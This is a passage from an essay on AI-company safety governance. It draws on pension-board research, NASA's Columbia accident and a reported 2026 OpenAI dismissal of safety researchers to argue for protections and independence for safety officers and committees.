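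Lack of skill doesn't explain the officials' results either. They had fairly strong financial backgrounds, and their effect remained after adjusting for experience. Inexperience did explain the weaker results of elected plan members. An extra 10% of seats held ex officio went with 1.35 percentage points more investment in the board's own state, and these local investments tended to do worse. Campaign contributions from the finance industry to officials on the board also went with lower returns. For a $10 billion fund, an extra $100,000 in contributions went with a return about a quarter of a percentage point lower. The 2019 presentation gives 0.24, while Kiger (2019), in *How Politicians Hurt Your Public Pension Plan*, gives 0.28.

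An extreme case is Paul Silvester, a Connecticut state treasurer who was convicted of taking bribes to direct pension money to certain private equity funds. He had an MBA, a professional qualification in investment analysis and experience as an investment banker, which would have satisfied a rule requiring expertise. His state put $27.5 million into one of the funds in 1998 and got a return of −34.4% a year.

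The study doesn't show that a company should choose the members of its safety committee individually rather than by office. Officials appointed by another official did worse than those who held their seats ex officio. Kiger reports that outside professionals tend to make the best investment decisions, but in the published results, appointed members of the public did no better than appointed plan members. The interests a trustee brought to the board seem to have mattered more than whether the seat came with an office.

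Investment returns are also an imperfect guide to safety oversight. A pension fund eventually learns what each investment earned, but if a safety committee delays a model and nothing bad happens, nobody can tell whether the delay prevented an accident or was unnecessary. Private equity is only part of what a pension board oversees. A head of preparedness also has no voters or campaign donors.

For safety, the worst investments in the draft may matter more than the averages. Andonov and colleagues compared each investment with others of the same type and year. At the fifth percentile, where only one investment in twenty did worse, boards with no officials sitting by office were 15.7 points below the average for comparable investments, while boards with an above-median share of such officials were 21.5 points below. The best investments of boards with more such officials were closer to those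 of other boards. A safety committee exists mainly to prevent the worst outcomes, so members whose mistakes are concentrated among those outcomes would be a poor choice even if their average decision were sound.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A state treasurer's outside interests come from politics, while a safety officer's main conflict of interest usually comes from the employer, who pays the officer and can end the job. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 is evidence of how that dependence affects safety staff, although it doesn't directly concern anyone known to hold a committee seat.

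The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

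A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni put their case to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and a Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking to the press and believed they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. By their account, Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation, and Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing documents and had checked with his managers. They said Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end it, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, they said, she told the executive within minutes.

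OpenAI disputes this. It said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR the three employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations.

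Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations. It may have good reasons for that, and working on safety shouldn't excuse anyone from protecting secrets. However, the dismissals could frighten other staff even if OpenAI is right about these three. Korbak said the company told him, only in conversation, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. Colleagues who also deal with outside evaluators may not know what would get them dismissed, so the easiest way for them to be safe is to say less.

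California's protection for safety employees covers reports to the authorities and to managers, so it probably wouldn't settle a dispute about conversations with METR. One of the three employees' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but in November the company chose METR as one of four organisations to assess its safeguards.

Forlini reports that Korbak also said OpenAI's head of safety was at the meeting where Korbak learned he had lost his job. If the head of safety had held an ex officio seat on the SSC, the letter would have gone to someone on management's side of the dispute. That member could have recused themselves from discussing it. But safety officers are managers too, and a seat for their office doesn't necessarily give safety staff a voice.

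A seat could make an officer more dependent on management. If the officer has signed an advance resignation from the board that takes effect when the job ends, management can remove the officer's vote by firing them. An officer who knows this may soften an objection long before anyone threatens dismissal.

### How far an office shapes its holder

Supporters of ex officio seats could reply that an office does a lot to shape whoever holds it. A new head of safety inherits a file of past decisions and a staff who know the tests, and probably cares about the respect of other researchers. After a few months, the newcomer may reach much the same conclusions as the predecessor.

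The pension results partly support this. Treasurers changed many times between 1990 and 2011, yet boards with more officials kept earning less, presumably because each new official faced similar voters and donors. An office can evidently lead its successive holders to judge alike, but how they judge depends on the rewards and pressures that come with it. Similarly, the people in NASA's safety posts changed between 1986 and 2003, but safety staff remained silent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described an organisation's culture as a force that can persist through reorganisations and changes in key personnel.

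Staff and records also have less influence when the appointer wants a change. When a new administration filled the FDIC's two ex officio seats, the new members took the opposite side from their predecessors on bank mergers, although they had access to the same files.

Professional duty could be a stronger influence, but AI safety has few formal means of enforcing it. A licensed engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose the right to practice, but heads of preparedness are not licensed. Company law helps somewhat. In 2023, Delaware's Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that corporate officers must report serious warning signs in their own area to their superiors or the board. A head of safety who counts as a corporate officer would have that duty, but an ordinary employee with the same job might not.

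Concern for reputation best encourages independent judgment in people who can easily find another job. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research. Someone with that career history can risk annoying an employer. But a researcher who hopes to join another large developer might also worry about being seen as difficult.

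### Protections for the holder

Requiring directors to approve a safety officer's dismissal would do most to reduce the officer's dependence on management. Managers would have to give their reasons to the directors, who could ask for evidence and hear the officer's side. The company would still need to cut off the officer's access to its systems at once if it suspected a leak, so the rule could allow suspension on full pay and give the directors two weeks to decide. At OpenAI, the SSC would be a better choice for this than the Group's board, which has approved the launch plans that the officer may have opposed. The rule should also cover demotions, pay cuts and the removal of the officer's staff. Otherwise management could keep the officer but remove everyone who runs the tests.

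This protection wouldn't cover most safety employees, because the SSC can't hear every personnel case. OpenAI could help them by writing down what they may tell outside evaluators, which Korbak and colleagues asked for in their letter. The protection also wouldn't have done much at NASA, where people seem to have stayed silent more out of deference to the program's managers than out of fear of dismissal.

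Direct reporting to independent directors helps an officer whose manager is blocking a warning. The example of NASA's headquarters safety office suggests that access to the top isn't enough without authority and money. A safety officer who reports to the SSC should therefore have a budget that the committee approves. The officer should also meet the members regularly without other managers present. If these meetings happen only when something is wrong, asking for one will look like an accusation.

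With a right to have his dissent recorded, Rocha might have got his warning to the Mission Management Team. He thought he had to choose between accepting the refusal and going over his managers' heads. If NASA's procedures had required written disagreements to go straight to the team's chair, he could have objected without breaking the chain of command.

A right to dissent does little for people who prefer to keep quiet. The committee's chair should ask the safety officer for a signed opinion before each major decision. An officer who has to put "no concerns" in writing will probably look at the evidence more carefully. The opinion should be short and give reasons even if the officer has no objection, and management should have to answer it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized NASA for detailed processes that produced huge amounts of data and "unwarranted consensus" but little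 effective communication.

In 2002, the year before the Columbia accident, a task force proposed that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a shuttle for launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. The accident investigators didn't think this was a perfect solution, but they wanted an independent safety function with the power to stop preparations for a flight. Under such a rule, a launch can't go ahead until the safety office approves it. But the rule doesn't ensure that the office looks carefully, and an office that depends on the launch program for next year's budget may approve anyway.

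None of these protections would have stopped a state treasurer from favoring local investments, because the treasurer wasn't afraid to speak up. Conflicts of interest need limits on the interests themselves. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so a safety officer who delays a launch may lose money. Paying the officer entirely in cash would remove most of that conflict.

Sometimes a conflict of interest comes with the office, as it did for the chief scientist on OpenAI's committee of May 2024. In such cases, a company would do better to give the seat to someone else than to rely on recusal. Ohio's teachers' pension fund made a similar change in 2005, when it removed two state officials who held seats ex officio and added three appointed members of the public. Andonov and colleagues found that returns changed when funds changed the makeup of their boards, although only 37 funds in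 their sample did so.
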